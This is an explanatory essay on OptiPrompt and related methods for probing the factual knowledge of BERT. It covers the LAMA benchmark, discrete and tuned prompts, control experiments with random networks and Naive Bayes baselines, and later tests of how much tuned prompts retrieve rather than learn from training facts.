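# OptiPrompt and what factual probing measures

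## From handwritten questions to tuned vectors, 2019 to 2021

OptiPrompt is a method for drawing factual answers out of a language model by tuning the question while leaving the model unchanged. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) presented it in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. It is a form of factual probing, which tries to measure which facts a language model has stored by asking it to complete statements of them. A researcher might type "Dante was born in" and see whether the model supplies "Florence". OptiPrompt replaces the words around Dante's name with a short list of numbers that need not match any words, and adjusts those numbers until the model gives the right answers more often.

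The experiments used BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 and that is tiny by 2026 standards. The scores are outdated, but how to interpret them is still an interesting question. If a better prompt gets more right answers out of the same model, it is unclear whether the model stores more facts than people had thought.

### How BERT fills a blank

BERT takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. It first looks up each token's embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) with 768 entries in BERT-base, the smaller version of the model. Twelve layers of computation then mix the vectors of all positions, so that each token's vector comes to reflect the words on both sides of it.

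Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT, a network with 110 million parameters, to predict hidden words in text from English Wikipedia and a collection of books. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of these with a special token, [MASK], and adjusted the parameters to make the original tokens more probable. At a masked position, the trained network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers can therefore query it without further training by writing a question as a sentence with [MASK] in place of the answer.

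*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a benchmark called LAMA, which stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). Later work on prompts mostly uses the T-REx part of LAMA, which covers 41 relations from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. It has up to 1,000 facts per relation and about 34,000 in total. The researchers wrote one template for each relation, called the manual prompt, such as "[X] was born in [MASK]", where the subject's name replaces [X]. They define the model as knowing a fact if the correct object is its most probable prediction for [MASK].

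LAMA gives no credit for a correct answer ranked second. When Petroni and colleagues asked the larger BERT where Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born, it ranked Rome first and Florence, the correct answer, second with practically the same probability. LAMA also includes only objects that are a single token, because longer answers would introduce search settings that make the measurement less clear. The model can choose only from about 21,000 tokens shared by all the models in the original study, since a larger vocabulary makes the test harder.

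With the manual prompts, BERT-base got 31.1% of the T-REx facts right and BERT-large got 32.3%. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0%. A conventional extraction system that was given the Wikipedia sentences stating the facts scored 33.8%.

### The lower-bound claim

Petroni and colleagues knew that a different template can give a different score. For some relations, they found wordings that scored higher than their own and others that scored lower. They therefore argued that LAMA measures a lower bound on a model's knowledge. The argument needs three premises, and they did not state all of them.

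1. If the model ranks the correct object first, it stores the fact.
2. If it does not, the prompt may be at fault, so a wrong answer does not show that the fact is missing.
3. The prompt itself brings in no information about which object goes with which subject.

If all three assumptions hold, the score under any prompt is a lower bound on the number of stored facts. The best prompt found so far gives the highest bound, and searching for better prompts can only bring the estimate closer to the true number.

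A bad prompt can hide a fact that a model has learned. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, pointed out that a model may have learned Barack Obama's birthplace from a sentence beginning "The birth place of Barack Obama is", and may respond poorly to "was born in". A clearer example is LAMA's template for citizenship, "[X] is [MASK] citizen", on which BERT-base scored 0.0%. The wording calls for an adjective, but LAMA's expected answer is the name of a country. For the Norwegian Jens Evensen, the top answer was "Danish", which is the wrong nationality, but "Norwegian" would also have been marked wrong. Newer models are sensitive to wording too. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), rewording only the wrong options of a multiple-choice science test cut accuracy by 12 to 13% in models of one to eight billion parameters, and frontier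 models were also sensitive to phrasing.

The step from a right answer to a stored fact is shakier. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) give an example in *E-BERT*. BERT-base correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. It could have guessed both answers from the names, so there is no reason to think it knew either actor's native language.

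To see how much of the LAMA score came from names, Poerner and colleagues used two filters to build a harder subset, LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names"). The first deletes every fact whose answer appears inside the subject's name, as in a question about who makes the Apple Watch. It removed 12% of the facts they examined and 81% of those about manufacturers. The second puts each part of a person's name into the sentence "[X] is a common name in the following language: [MASK]", or the same sentence with "city" or "country" in place of "language", and deletes the fact if the correct answer is among BERT's top three. It removed more than half of the native-language questions.

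On what remained of T-REx, the manual prompts scored 21.8%, two points lower than always guessing the most common answers. The drop is only a rough measure of guesswork, because the filters delete any fact whose subject's name gives away the answer, and BERT may well have stored some of those facts too. But it shows that a right answer is weaker evidence of knowledge than LAMA's definition implies, even with untuned prompts.

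The assumption that the prompt brings in no information is fairly safe when a person writes the template without looking at the answers. It is less safe when researchers use other facts to choose the prompt. Researchers who did so tuned their prompts on Wikidata facts and kept every LAMA test fact out of that training set. This protects the lower-bound claim only if facts about some subjects cannot help to predict a fact about another. Zhong and colleagues illustrate this condition with the example that learning Dante was born in Florence should reveal nothing about where John Donne was born. That seems right for a single pair of people, but it is much less obvious for hundreds of facts of the same relation, and Zhong and colleagues went on to show that tuned prompts do learn from them.

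### Two searches among words

Jiang and colleagues made the first systematic search for prompts, and their collection is called LPAQA. They generated candidates by mining and paraphrasing. To mine prompts, they searched Wikipedia for sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a training fact and kept the words in between, or used a grammatical parse when the words that express the relation are elsewhere, as in "the capital of France is Paris". To paraphrase, they translated an existing prompt into German and back, which yields several variants. They then tested each candidate on the training facts and kept the one with the most correct answers.

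For religion, the mined prompt "x who converted to y" beat the manual prompt "x is affiliated with the y religion" by 60 percentage points. Changing "plays in" to "plays at" in the template for sports positions raised accuracy by 23 points. Across all relations, the best single prompts raised BERT-base's accuracy from 31.1% to 34.1%, and a weighted mixture of many prompts raised it to 39.6%.

They also counted how often at least one of their prompts produced the correct object. For BERT-base, the figure was 52.6% with their most successful set of candidate prompts, higher than the 48.6% that OptiPrompt later reached over all relations on the same model. Taken literally, the lower-bound argument would let them report 52.6% as a lower bound on what the model knows. They treated it only as an upper bound on what their prompts could achieve, which was sensible because picking the successful prompt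 for each question requires knowing the answer. With enough different prompts, almost any common word would be the model's top prediction for at least one of them. The lower-bound claim requires choosing a single prompt for the whole relation before seeing the test data.

Jiang and colleagues had tried to let the model's gradients guide the wording directly, and dropped the idea because the search was unstable and the results often were not natural English. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, accepted the unnatural English. Their prompt consists of the subject, five or seven "trigger" tokens that are the same for every subject of a relation, and the blank. The search goes like this:

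- Every trigger token starts out as the mask token.
- The program computes a gradient, which tells how the probability of the correct answers would change if one trigger's embedding moved a little in any direction. Multiplying this gradient with the embedding of each token in the vocabulary gives a quick estimate of what swapping in that token would do.
- The program takes the most promising candidates, runs the model with each of them, and keeps the best.
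- After many such rounds, the prompt that did best on held-out development facts wins.

For citizenship, the search produced "[X] m³ badminton pieces internationally representing [MASK]". This isn't natural English, although "internationally representing" does suggest a country. With this prompt, the model got 45.8% of the citizenship facts right, compared with none for the manual prompt. LPAQA's "[X] is a citizen of [MASK]" reached 41.5%, so a plain English prompt was enough for most of the improvement.

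Shin and colleagues presented prompting as safer than the usual way of inspecting a model, which is to train a small classifier on its internal vectors. The classifier has its own parameters and can learn the task from its training data, so it can appear to find knowledge the model never had. They argued that a prompt adds no large set of parameters and gives a lower bound on what the model knows. They were surprised that RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, scored lower than BERT with their prompts, but because the scores were only lower bounds, they did not conclude that it knew less. However, a program selects the five tokens in their prompts by looking at up to 1,000 facts per relation, so the tokens can carry information about those facts. Shin and colleagues saw at least part of this danger, since they excluded proper nouns and any token that appeared as an answer in the training facts.

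### From tokens to free vectors

The network receives vectors from a lookup table rather than words, and AutoPrompt can search only among the roughly 30,000 vectors in that table. Zhong and colleagues considered this restriction artificial. The search is also slow, because AutoPrompt has to rerun the model for each candidate token. An optimiser that can choose any vector can follow the gradient directly.

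OptiPrompt's basic template is

[X] [V]₁ [V]₂ … [V]ₘ [MASK]

where [X] is the subject's name, in ordinary tokens, and each [V] is a vector of the same length as BERT's embeddings. This makes it a continuous prompt (many authors say soft prompt), as against the discrete prompts of LPAQA and AutoPrompt, which consist of vocabulary tokens. Each relation gets its own set of vectors, and all subjects of the relation share them.

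Tuning means lowering a loss. For a relation r with training facts D, that loss is

L(r) = −(1/|D|) · Σ log P([MASK] = o | t(s))

Here t(s) is the template with subject s in place, o is the correct object, and the sum runs over all pairs of subject and object in D. The formula gives the average negative log-probability of the correct object. A fact whose correct object gets a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the sum, and one whose correct object gets one in a hundred adds about 4.6, so the facts the prompt predicts worst have the most influence on training.

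In each round of tuning, the program puts a batch of 16 subjects into the template, passes them through BERT and computes the loss from the probabilities of the correct objects. It traces the loss back through the network to the [V] vectors and shifts them slightly in the direction that lowers it. Everything else stays frozen, including the twelve layers, the embeddings of the real words and the output stage. Zhong and colleagues reused the facts that Shin and colleagues had collected, 800 per relation for training and 200 for development, although some relations had fewer. They used Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.003, and went through the training facts ten times, which is only 500 updates for a relation with 800 facts. At test time, the program puts a new subject into the template and takes the most probable token in LAMA's vocabulary as the answer.

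The vectors have to start somewhere. In the simple version the researchers fix m at five or ten and begin with random values. In the other version they begin with the manual prompt, which settles both how many vectors there are and where they stand. "[X] is [MASK] citizen" becomes

[X] [V]₁ [MASK] [V]₂

with [V]₁ starting at the embedding of "is" and [V]₂ at that of "citizen". From there the vectors drift wherever the loss takes them. The landscape of possible prompts has many dips in which a gradient search can get stuck, and a sentence that already makes some sense is a reasonable place to set out from.

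OptiPrompt tunes five vectors of 768 numbers for each relation, or 3,840 numbers in total. That is tiny compared with BERT's 110 million parameters but large compared with a discrete prompt, whose five tokens, chosen from a vocabulary of 30,000, carry at most about 74 bits of information. Shin and colleagues had distrusted classifiers because of their learned parameters, and OptiPrompt reintroduces learned parameters at the input. It also needs access to the model's gradients, so it cannot be used on models that a company offers only through an interface. Zhong and colleagues expected discrete prompts to remain necessary for those models.

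*Give Me the Facts!*, a later survey by Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023), groups AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt as methods that optimise the input directly, separate from LPAQA, which mines and paraphrases prompts. The same group includes the soft prompts that Qin and Eisner published in the same year as OptiPrompt.

### The scores

Zhong and colleagues ran all the prompts on BERT-base. The table shows the results in per cent. The LPAQA row uses the best single prompt per relation, not the mixture.

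| Prompt | One-to-one (2 relations) | Many-to-one (23) | Many-to-many (16) | All 41 | LAMA-UHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 68.0 | 32.4 | 24.7 | 31.1 | 21.8 |
| LPAQA | 65.0 | 35.9 | 27.9 | 34.1 | 28.7 |
| AutoPrompt, 5 tokens | 58.0 | 46.5 | 34.0 | 42.2 | 31.3 |
| OptiPrompt, 5 random vectors | 49.6 | 53.1 | 39.4 | 47.6 | 37.5 |
| OptiPrompt, 10 random vectors | 60.7 | 53.2 | 39.2 | 48.1 | 37.9 |
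| OptiPrompt, manual start | 59.6 | 54.1 | 40.1 | 48.6 | 38.4 |

The best version of OptiPrompt beat AutoPrompt by 6.4 points on the whole test and by 7.1 points on LAMA-UHN, which leaves out facts that can be guessed from names, so such guesses do not explain the lead. Shin and colleagues had reported 42.9% for AutoPrompt's five-token prompts. Zhong and colleagues got 42.2% when they reran them and suspected a difference in the vocabulary, but this 0.7-point difference is much smaller than OptiPrompt's lead. Starting from the manual prompt helped by at most a point overall, which suggests that most of the advantage comes from using vectors that do not have to match real tokens.

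The paper calls its average "micro-averaged", which usually means the share of correct answers across all facts. Its formula instead averages the accuracies of the 41 relations, so "member of", with 225 test facts, counts as much as "diplomatic relation", with 996. Jiang and colleagues had used the term in the same way, to distinguish this average from one over distinct answers. The choice of average matters little here. Weighting the paper's per-relation results by the number of facts gives about 41.7% for AutoPrompt and 47.8% for OptiPrompt, a gap of roughly 2,100 facts out of 34,000.

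Tuning lowered accuracy on one-to-one relations, against the trend. On the two relations of this kind, "capital" and its inverse "capital of", the manual prompt scored 68.0% and OptiPrompt, starting from that prompt, scored 59.6%. Zhong and colleagues speculate that very few prompts bring out this relation well and that a gradient search has trouble finding them. Their per-relation results suggest that scarce data may also have contributed. Almost the whole loss came from "capital of", where accuracy fell from 73.8% to 56.7%, compared with a drop from 62.1% to 61.3% on "capital". Shin and colleagues had found only 310 facts to tune on for "capital of", the fewest of all 41 relations. However, "official language" had only 311, and OptiPrompt improved on the manual prompt there by four points.

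The gains elsewhere were also very uneven. Accuracy on musicians' record labels rose from 4.2% with AutoPrompt to 45.5% with OptiPrompt, and accuracy on people's occupations rose from 13.6% to 35.7%. On place of birth, the relation in the Dante example, OptiPrompt reached 20.6%, slightly below the 21.1% for the handwritten "[X] was born in [MASK]".

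## The control experiments of 2021

Zhong and colleagues questioned whether OptiPrompt's lead over AutoPrompt showed that BERT stores more facts than people had thought. Their concern came from linguistic probing, in which researchers train classifiers, called probes, to detect grammar in a network's internal vectors. A probe can learn from its training examples which words are usually nouns, and a tuned prompt could likewise learn facts from its training examples.

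### Two controls from linguistic probing

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, so that "cat" might count as a verb wherever it occurs. They then trained the same kind of probe on these tags. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to memorise them word by word.

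Hewitt and Liang tried this on vectors from ELMo, a language model of BERT's generation. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. A simpler linear probe did almost as well on the real tags (97.2%) but scored only 71.2% on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. The linear probe's selectivity is 26.0 points, compared with 4.5 for the hidden-layer probe, so its score on the real tags is better evidence about ELMo.

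Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, left the labels alone and removed information from the vectors. Their control function might, for example, replace each vector with one that depends only on the word and ignores the sentence around it. They then ask how much the original vector adds:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

Here T is the tag, R is the vector and c is the control function. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The true gain can't be negative, because processing a vector can't add information to it. In practice, researchers have to train a separate probe to estimate each term. For part-of-speech tags, the estimated gain of BERT over simple word vectors was slightly negative in six of eleven languages.

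Pimentel and colleagues also rejected the worry itself, arguing that in information-theoretic terms a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it are the same thing. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) defended the distinction in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*. They split the probe's expected loss into three parts:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(T) is the uncertainty in the tags, which is fixed. The last term measures how far the probe's predictions q are from p, the true probabilities of the tags given the vectors. A low loss can therefore come from informative vectors or from a probe that has fitted the task closely. Zhu and Rudzicz also derived that the control task and the control function have the same error, up to a constant, when the randomisation is perfect. Their experiments support this only weakly. Across more than 10,000 probe settings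 per language, the rank correlation between the two measures was between 0.09 and 0.16, although the accuracy and loss versions of a single control correlated just as weakly.

Researchers still use these controls. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents control tasks as a baseline for probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies them to Llama and Qwen models to check that a probe has learned more than a vector's position in a chain of reasoning.

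### What the training facts give away

Before testing any prompts, Zhong and colleagues checked whether the training facts help predict the test facts. They fitted two simple classifiers to the training facts, with no language model, and ran them on LAMA.

One classifier always gives the majority label, the most frequent answer for the relation among the training facts, and scored 17.3%. Some relations are very lopsided. French is the answer for 60% of the native-language facts, and Antarctica is the answer for 72% of the continent facts. Petroni and colleagues had reported 22.0% for a similar baseline, but they counted the frequencies in the test facts, so their figure is the highest possible score for giving the same answer to every fact in a relation.

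The other classifier, Naive Bayes, also looks at the words in the subject's name. It picks the object o with the highest value of

P(o | r) · P(w₁ | o) · P(w₂ | o) · …

where r is the relation and w₁, w₂ and so on are the words of the name. It estimates each word's probability from counts:

P(w | o) = (count(o, w) + 1) / Σ (count(o, w′) + 1)

with the sum running over all words w′ in the vocabulary. The paper writes the word term as P(o | w), but its count formula divides by a total over words, which gives P(w | o). That is also what Bayes' rule calls for.

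As an example with invented counts, take the relation "member of" and the subject Ghana Football Association. Suppose 40 of 200 training facts have the answer NATO and 20 have the answer FIFA. The names in each group contain 60 words in total and the vocabulary has 940 words, so both denominators are 1,000. "Football" occurs 18 times in the FIFA names, "Association" 14 times and "Ghana" never. None of the three occurs in the NATO names.

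- NATO: 0.2 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 0.0000000002
- FIFA: 0.1 × 1/1,000 × 19/1,000 × 15/1,000 = 0.0000000285

FIFA scores about 140 times higher than NATO, although NATO is the more common answer. Adding one to every count prevents a new word like "Ghana" from making the whole product zero.

Naive Bayes scored 24.6% on LAMA. On the "member of" facts it scored 59.6%, while always predicting the majority label scored 2.2%. It appeared to learn that anything with "football" in its name belongs to FIFA. On manufacturers, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 62.0%, because names like "BMW M Coupe" contain the answer. Poerner and colleagues had shown that BERT can guess from names, but this classifier had seen no text except the training facts. The lower-bound claim holds only if facts about some subjects don't help predict facts about others, and for many relations they clearly do.

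### Prompts for a network that stores no facts

To test whether a prompt can use these patterns, Zhong and colleagues took a network with BERT's architecture, gave it random weights, and tuned prompts for it on the usual training facts. This random-model control corresponds to Pimentel and colleagues' control function. The network stores no facts, so its correct answers must come from the training facts through the tuned prompt.

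Zhong and colleagues suspected that a completely random network is hard to tune prompts for and might therefore understate what a prompt can learn. They added a random-embeddings control, which keeps BERT's pretrained layers and randomises only the token embeddings (and with them the output stage, which uses the same table). "Football" then gets a meaningless but consistent vector. A prompt can still exploit the link between "football" and FIFA, but anything BERT's embedding had captured about the word is gone. Zhong and colleagues compare this to Hewitt and Liang's control task, which randomised the labels rather than the inputs. They also fine-tuned the randomised networks, adjusting all their weights on the training facts, to better estimate how much there is to learn.

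Averaging the paper's results over the 41 relations gives these accuracies in per cent:

| Network | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random embeddings | 4.0 | 20.3 | 25.8 |
| Random model | 0.0 | 16.6 | 21.0 |

The paper also reports 19.9% for OptiPrompt on the random model. This figure comes from a comparison of several language models, with different training facts and a reduced test set.

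About 15.9 of the 16.6 points come from majority labels. On a random network, OptiPrompt mostly finds vectors that push the output towards one token whatever the subject is, so it does about as well as always giving the majority label. The main exception is the languages people speak, where it got 25.3% right by answering sometimes English and sometimes French. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it used the names or just mixed the two answers in roughly the right proportion.

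With random embeddings, OptiPrompt got 45.8% of the "member of" facts right. Always predicting the majority label would get only 2.2% right, so the prompt must have used something about the names. Fine-tuning did even better, which means the training facts contain patterns the prompts did not capture.

### Majority labels on the real BERT

AutoPrompt's prompts can carry information from the training facts, even though AutoPrompt scored zero on the random model. For six relations, its prompt made the real BERT give the majority label more than 95% of the time. For the positions that people hold, the prompt was "[X] explorers voting municipal → consecrated [MASK]", and BERT answered "bishop" for every subject in the test. That answer was right 27.2% of the time, compared with 8.0% for the manual prompt. Shin and colleagues had excluded proper nouns and correct answers from their trigger tokens,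 but those exclusions still allowed "consecrated".

Even LPAQA's prompts, which are in ordinary English, can raise accuracy by drawing out the most common answer. For the same relation, LPAQA adds one word to the manual prompt, changing "[X] has the position of [MASK]" to "[X] has the position of a [MASK]". The share of subjects for whom BERT answers "bishop" rises from 9.5% to 50.9%, although only 27.3% of the test facts have that answer. Accuracy doubles to 16.1%. Anyone could have written the version with "a" without looking at data, and it is arguably the better sentence, but a search that keeps whichever wording scores best on the training facts will favour one that happens to draw out the most common answer.

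### Easy and hard facts

Zhong and colleagues then divided the LAMA test by whether the training facts are enough to predict the answer. LAMA-easy contains the 10,546 facts that at least one of three models got right: Naive Bayes, the fine-tuned network with random embeddings, or the fine-tuned random network. LAMA-hard contains the other 23,493. The accuracies below are percentages for the pretrained BERT-base.

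| Prompt | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| LPAQA | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt beats the manual prompts by 26.7 points on easy facts but only 2.4 on hard ones. OptiPrompt beats them by 34.1 points on easy facts and 8.7 on hard ones. Weighting the per-relation results by the number of facts gives OptiPrompt about 6,200 more correct answers than the manual prompts. Roughly 4,200 of these, or two thirds, are on easy facts, which make up less than a third of the test.

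OptiPrompt beats AutoPrompt by 7.4 points on easy facts and 6.3 on hard ones. The easy figure is somewhat fragile because every relation counts equally in the average, however few easy facts it has. "Capital of" has only one, which AutoPrompt got right and OptiPrompt got wrong, and that answer lowers OptiPrompt's easy average by 2.4 points. The hard subset has at least 86 facts for every relation, so no single answer affects its average this much.

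Two relations show how differently the same method can behave:

| Condition | Genre | Place of birth |
|---|---|---|
| Manual prompt | 0.8 | 21.1 |
| AutoPrompt | 55.3 | 19.5 |
| OptiPrompt | 63.6 | 20.6 |
| OptiPrompt, random embeddings | 55.4 | 3.2 |
| OptiPrompt, random model | 55.3 | 0.3 |
| OptiPrompt, easy facts only | 92.9 | 75.2 |
| OptiPrompt, hard facts only | 24.0 | 14.0 |
| Manual prompt, hard facts only | 0.3 | 14.4 |

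For genre, the majority label is jazz. A prompt on a random network, which contains no information about musicians, scores 55.3% by answering jazz, and AutoPrompt gets exactly the same score on the real BERT. Learning that most of the answers are jazz is therefore enough to explain AutoPrompt's improvement over the manual prompt's 0.8%. OptiPrompt scores eight points higher than AutoPrompt. It got about 95 of the 396 hard facts right, while the manual prompt got one. No model fitted to the training facts had predicted these answers, so they are decent evidence that BERT contains facts the manual wording failed to retrieve.

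For place of birth, the random model gets almost no answers right, and even a fine-tuned random network reaches only 6.4%. The training facts help little here, so OptiPrompt's correct answers must come mostly from BERT's pretraining. But tuning did not improve on the handwritten prompt's score. The control also cannot distinguish birthplaces that BERT stores from those it guesses from the person's name, since both depend on pretraining.

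### Why the control score cannot be subtracted

OptiPrompt scores 48.6% on BERT and 16.6% on a random model. The difference of 32.0 percentage points is close to the manual prompts' 31.1%, but it is not a valid estimate of the facts BERT knows, because it can be too high or too low.

Subtracting the random model's score can remove too much, because a model may store a fact that is also easy to guess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 musicians play jazz and that a model stores the genres of 50 of the musicians, 25 of whom play jazz. If a prompt draws out every stored genre and makes the model answer "jazz" for everyone else, the model gets 65 right, the 50 it stores and 15 it guesses. A random model with a tuned prompt gets 40. The difference is 25, half the number of genres the model stores. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) describe the general problem in *Conditional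 probing*. Comparing a representation with a baseline can show that the representation is more useful, but cannot isolate the information that the baseline lacks. They propose giving the probe the baseline's information as well and measuring what the representation adds to it.

The control can also remove too little, because a prompt may learn more from the training facts when the network is pretrained. AutoPrompt, for example, scored zero on the random model but found prompts that make the pretrained model produce majority labels.

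Controls with random labels are also problematic when the probe is a prompt. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on randomly assigned part-of-speech tags. That result would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a pretrained model does not help with a random task.

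### How Zhong and colleagues read the results

"Factual Probing Is [MASK]" concludes that OptiPrompt is better than AutoPrompt both at learning from the training facts and at eliciting facts from the model. As evidence for better eliciting, it cites OptiPrompt's lead on hard facts and gives examples. For the city where the Norwegian politician Francis Hagerup worked, BERT predicted London (the majority label) with LPAQA's prompt, Copenhagen with AutoPrompt's and, correctly, Oslo with OptiPrompt's. But tuning also made some predictions worse. BERT correctly placed the mountain Snowdon in Europe with LPAQA's prompt, but in Antarctica with AutoPrompt's and OptiPrompt's.

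"Factual Probing Is [MASK]" acknowledges limits to the split between easy and hard facts. A hard fact is one that three particular models failed to predict, but a better model might still predict it from patterns in the training facts. BERT may also store some of the easy facts. Untuned manual prompts score 41.5% on the easy subset, so a prompt doesn't always have to learn an easy fact to get it right. Some easy facts can be guessed from the name alone, such as Sarajevo being the capital of Sarajevo Canton. The experiments don't show whether any single prediction came from the class frequencies, a word in the name, what BERT knows about such words, or stored knowledge of that person or place. OptiPrompt's 6.3-point lead on hard facts is good evidence that it elicits more than AutoPrompt does, but I would not treat it as a count of newly discovered facts.

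The controls are more useful for comparing models. With OptiPrompt, BERT-large scored 52.7% on the reduced test set and BERT-base scored 50.8%. BERT-large has three times as many parameters, so it might just be better at exploiting the training facts. But in the random-model control, the larger network scored slightly lower than the smaller one, 19.3% against 19.9%. Zhong and colleagues took this as a reason to think that BERT-large does store 1 or 2% more of the LAMA facts. Their argument would be weaker if prompts are harder to tune for a larger random network, which may be the case. However, BERT-large also led by a similar margin with manual prompts, which involve no tuning, scoring 32.2% against 30.6%.

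RoBERTa trailed BERT-large by 4.9 points with OptiPrompt but by only 2.6 after fine-tuning. Part of this narrowing may reflect what RoBERTa learned from the training facts, rather than any knowledge the prompts had missed, because a randomly initialised RoBERTa also gained more from fine-tuning than a randomly initialised BERT-large, reaching 21.4% against 19.6%.

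## How much of the gain is retrieval: tests from 2021 to 2024

In the same week of April 2021, Qin and Eisner published nearly the same method in *Learning How to Ask* but drew the opposite conclusion. They tuned vectors inside BERT-base, reached 50.7% on T-REx, and concluded that people had underestimated what language models know. Over the next three years, several groups tested how much of such a gain comes from facts the model has stored.

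### The case for underestimated knowledge

Qin and Eisner give the example of "performed until his death in", which suits the singer Cab Calloway but not the painter Mary Cassatt. Tuning can weaken "performed" and "his" until the prompt works for both. They also combine many prompts for each relation:

P(y | x, r) = Σ P(t | r) · P(y | t, x)

Here x is the subject, y is a possible answer, and t is one of the prompts for relation r. The sum combines the predictions of all the prompts, each multiplied by a learned weight P(t | r).

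For their best result, they started from LPAQA's mined prompts, about 28 per relation, and tuned the prompts' vectors at the input and in every layer of BERT. This required roughly 1.4 million parameters per relation, compared with 3,840 for OptiPrompt. The extra parameters added little, since tuning only the input vectors gave 48.8%, almost the same as OptiPrompt's 48.6%.

Prompts that started as random vectors reached 48.1%. Qin and Eisner took this as a sign that the knowledge is easy to elicit, but the prompts could also have reached this score by learning many answers from the training facts. Zhong and colleagues had shown with their random-model control that prompts can learn answers this way.

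A second experiment gives better evidence for Qin and Eisner's view. They split the facts so that no answer appears in both the training and test sets. A prompt can't gain here by learning which answers are common, because every training answer is wrong in the test set. The table compares tuned mixtures with the mined prompts they started from, in per cent.

| Model and split | Untuned | Tuned | Gain |
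|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, ordinary split | 34.1 | 50.7 | 16.6 |
| BERT-base, no shared answers | 18.9 | 23.0 | 4.1 |
| BERT-large, ordinary split | 39.4 | 51.6 | 12.2 |
| BERT-large, no shared answers | 23.8 | 27.0 | 3.2 |

The gain shrinks to about a quarter of its size but doesn't disappear, so tuning does something besides teaching the prompt common answers. Part of the shrinkage comes from a harder test. The test set holds only about a tenth of the facts, so an answer shared by more than a tenth of a relation's facts usually has to go into the training set. The answers left for the test are less common, and the untuned prompts also do much worse on them. Relative to the untuned score, tuning added 22% for BERT-base on this split and 49% on the ordinary one.

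This split may also lower a tuned prompt's score, because tuning raises the probability of the training answers, all of which are wrong in the test. A prompt tuned to favour "jazz" loses points even if it also retrieves stored genres better than before. The improvement in retrieval could therefore be larger than 4.1 points. But tuning can also make the model more likely to produce the right kind of word, such as a country rather than an adjective, even when the answers are new. Some of the 4.1 points may therefore come from lucky guesses among words of the right kind.

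### A test set with evenly spread answers

In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021), Cao, Lin and colleagues built WIKI-UNI, a test set in which every answer to a relation occurs equally often. They drew facts for LAMA's 41 relations at random from Wikidata and counted how often each answer occurred. They deleted the answers below the median count and cut the others down to the median, which left about 70,000 facts. On average, the five most common answers to a relation cover 48% of its facts in LAMA but only 8% in WIKI-UNI.

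BERT-large's predictions barely reflected this difference. With the manual prompts, its five most frequent predictions for a relation covered 58% of the facts in LAMA and 52% in WIKI-UNI. Its accuracy fell from 30.36% on LAMA to 16.47% on WIKI-UNI.

Cao and colleagues then replaced the subject with a mask, as in "[MASK] was born in [MASK]", and recorded the probabilities at the second mask. These probabilities show the prompt bias, which is the preference for certain answers that a prompt produces without a subject. In more than half of the relations, the prompt bias correlated above 0.6 with the distribution of BERT's predictions for real subjects. Cao and colleagues concluded that BERT mostly guesses among the answers a prompt favours, and that the subject has only a moderate influence.

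Newman, Choubey and Rajani (2021), in *P-Adapters*, replied that the subject still matters for the top prediction, even if the overall distributions are similar. They trained small networks that rewrite a prompt's vectors before BERT's first layer. Accuracy rose by 13 points when they left the subject's vectors unchanged.

Cao and colleagues also found that a prompt scores higher on LAMA when its bias is closer to the distribution of LAMA's answers. They measured the distance by KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The manual prompts had a divergence of 12.27 and an accuracy of 30.36%, LPAQA's mined prompts had 10.40 and 39.49%, and AutoPrompt had 10.27 and 40.36%. For predicting the city where a person worked, the prompt "x was born in y" scored 40.25%, while "x used to work in y" scored 11.01%. They concluded that better prompts fit the answer distribution more closely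 but do not retrieve more facts.

The last step is hasty, because the divergence also falls when a prompt makes clear what kind of answer to give. "Used to work in" could be followed by an industry as easily as a city. Another of their experiments suggests that this matters. When they put ten solved examples before the manual prompt for work location, the share of predictions that were cities rose by 71 percentage points and accuracy by 26. Across all relations, the examples raised accuracy from 30.36% to 36.23%. But among candidates of the right type, the correct answer moved down the ranking almost as often as it moved up.

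Cao and colleagues did not test OptiPrompt. Newman and colleagues tested a similar method, P-tuning, which learns nine vectors per relation. With BERT-base, P-tuning's accuracy fell from 49.6% on LAMA to 23.8% on WIKI-UNI. Prompts in ordinary English, averaged over many wordings, fell from 15.7% to 6.9%, so the tuned prompts did not lose a larger share of their accuracy than the untuned ones. The tuned prompts' lead of 16.9 points on WIKI-UNI probably overstates their advantage over a good handwritten prompt, because the average for the English prompts includes many poor wordings.

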